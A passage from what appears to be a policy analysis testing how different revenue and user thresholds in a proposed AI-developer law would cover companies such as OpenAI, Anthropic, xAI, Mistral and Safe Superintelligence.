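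Safe Superintelligence is the most worrying developer that the "or" rule misses. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, enough to spend $1 billion a year for only about three years unless investors provided more. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is above the research threshold or far below it. Under the sample rule it would probably owe the basic duties, because $100 million does not pay for much frontier research. Zhipu would owe them too, and Mistral probably would. The lower tier would therefore cover all three developers that the "or" rule misses, at a cost they can afford.

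Leaving out Character.AI is reasonable if the duties concern catastrophic risk, since other companies train most of the models it uses. A law about emotional dependence on chatbots would need a different trigger, based on what the product does.

### Halving and doubling the threshold

A legislature might set the revenue threshold at $250 million, $500 million or $1 billion. The table applies each figure to the same ten developers, using revenue from two different years and including affiliates.

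| Revenue threshold | Covered on 2024 revenue | Covered on 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | 5: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | 5: the same |
| $500 million | 4: OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI | 5: the same, with Anthropic |
| $1 billion | 4: OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI | 5: the same, with Anthropic |

In 2025, xAI had revenue of $3.2 billion and Mistral had perhaps $200 million, and any threshold between those figures covers the same five companies. On 2024 revenue, halving the threshold adds Anthropic and doubling it changes nothing. xAI on its own had earned very little, and is on the 2024 lists only because the affiliate clause would have counted the revenue of X and SpaceX, which Elon Musk also controlled.

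The exact revenue threshold matters little when a company grows fast. Anthropic's revenue multiplied by about 12 between 2024 and 2025. At that rate, revenue doubles in a little over three months, so doubling the threshold delays a company's duties by about that long if the regulator measures revenue continuously. Measuring only once a year can delay them by up to a year. Lawmakers who want to cover such companies in time would gain more from shortening the look-back period than from lowering the threshold.

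The exact threshold matters more for companies that grow slowly or are close to it. Mistral's chief executive said in early 2026 that he expected more than €1 billion of revenue that year. If he was right, Mistral's 2026 revenue will exceed $500 million but may only just exceed $1 billion, so the choice between those thresholds could decide whether it carries the full duties in 2027.

Changing the user threshold gives a similar result. If it doubled to 90 million, the five companies above 45 million would probably all still exceed it, though DeepSeek's figure is an outside estimate and Grok's is only 30% above the doubled threshold. Halving the threshold to 22.5 million would still leave out Character.AI, by about 2.5 million users. It might bring in Mistral or Zhipu, but neither company has to publish the figures needed to check.
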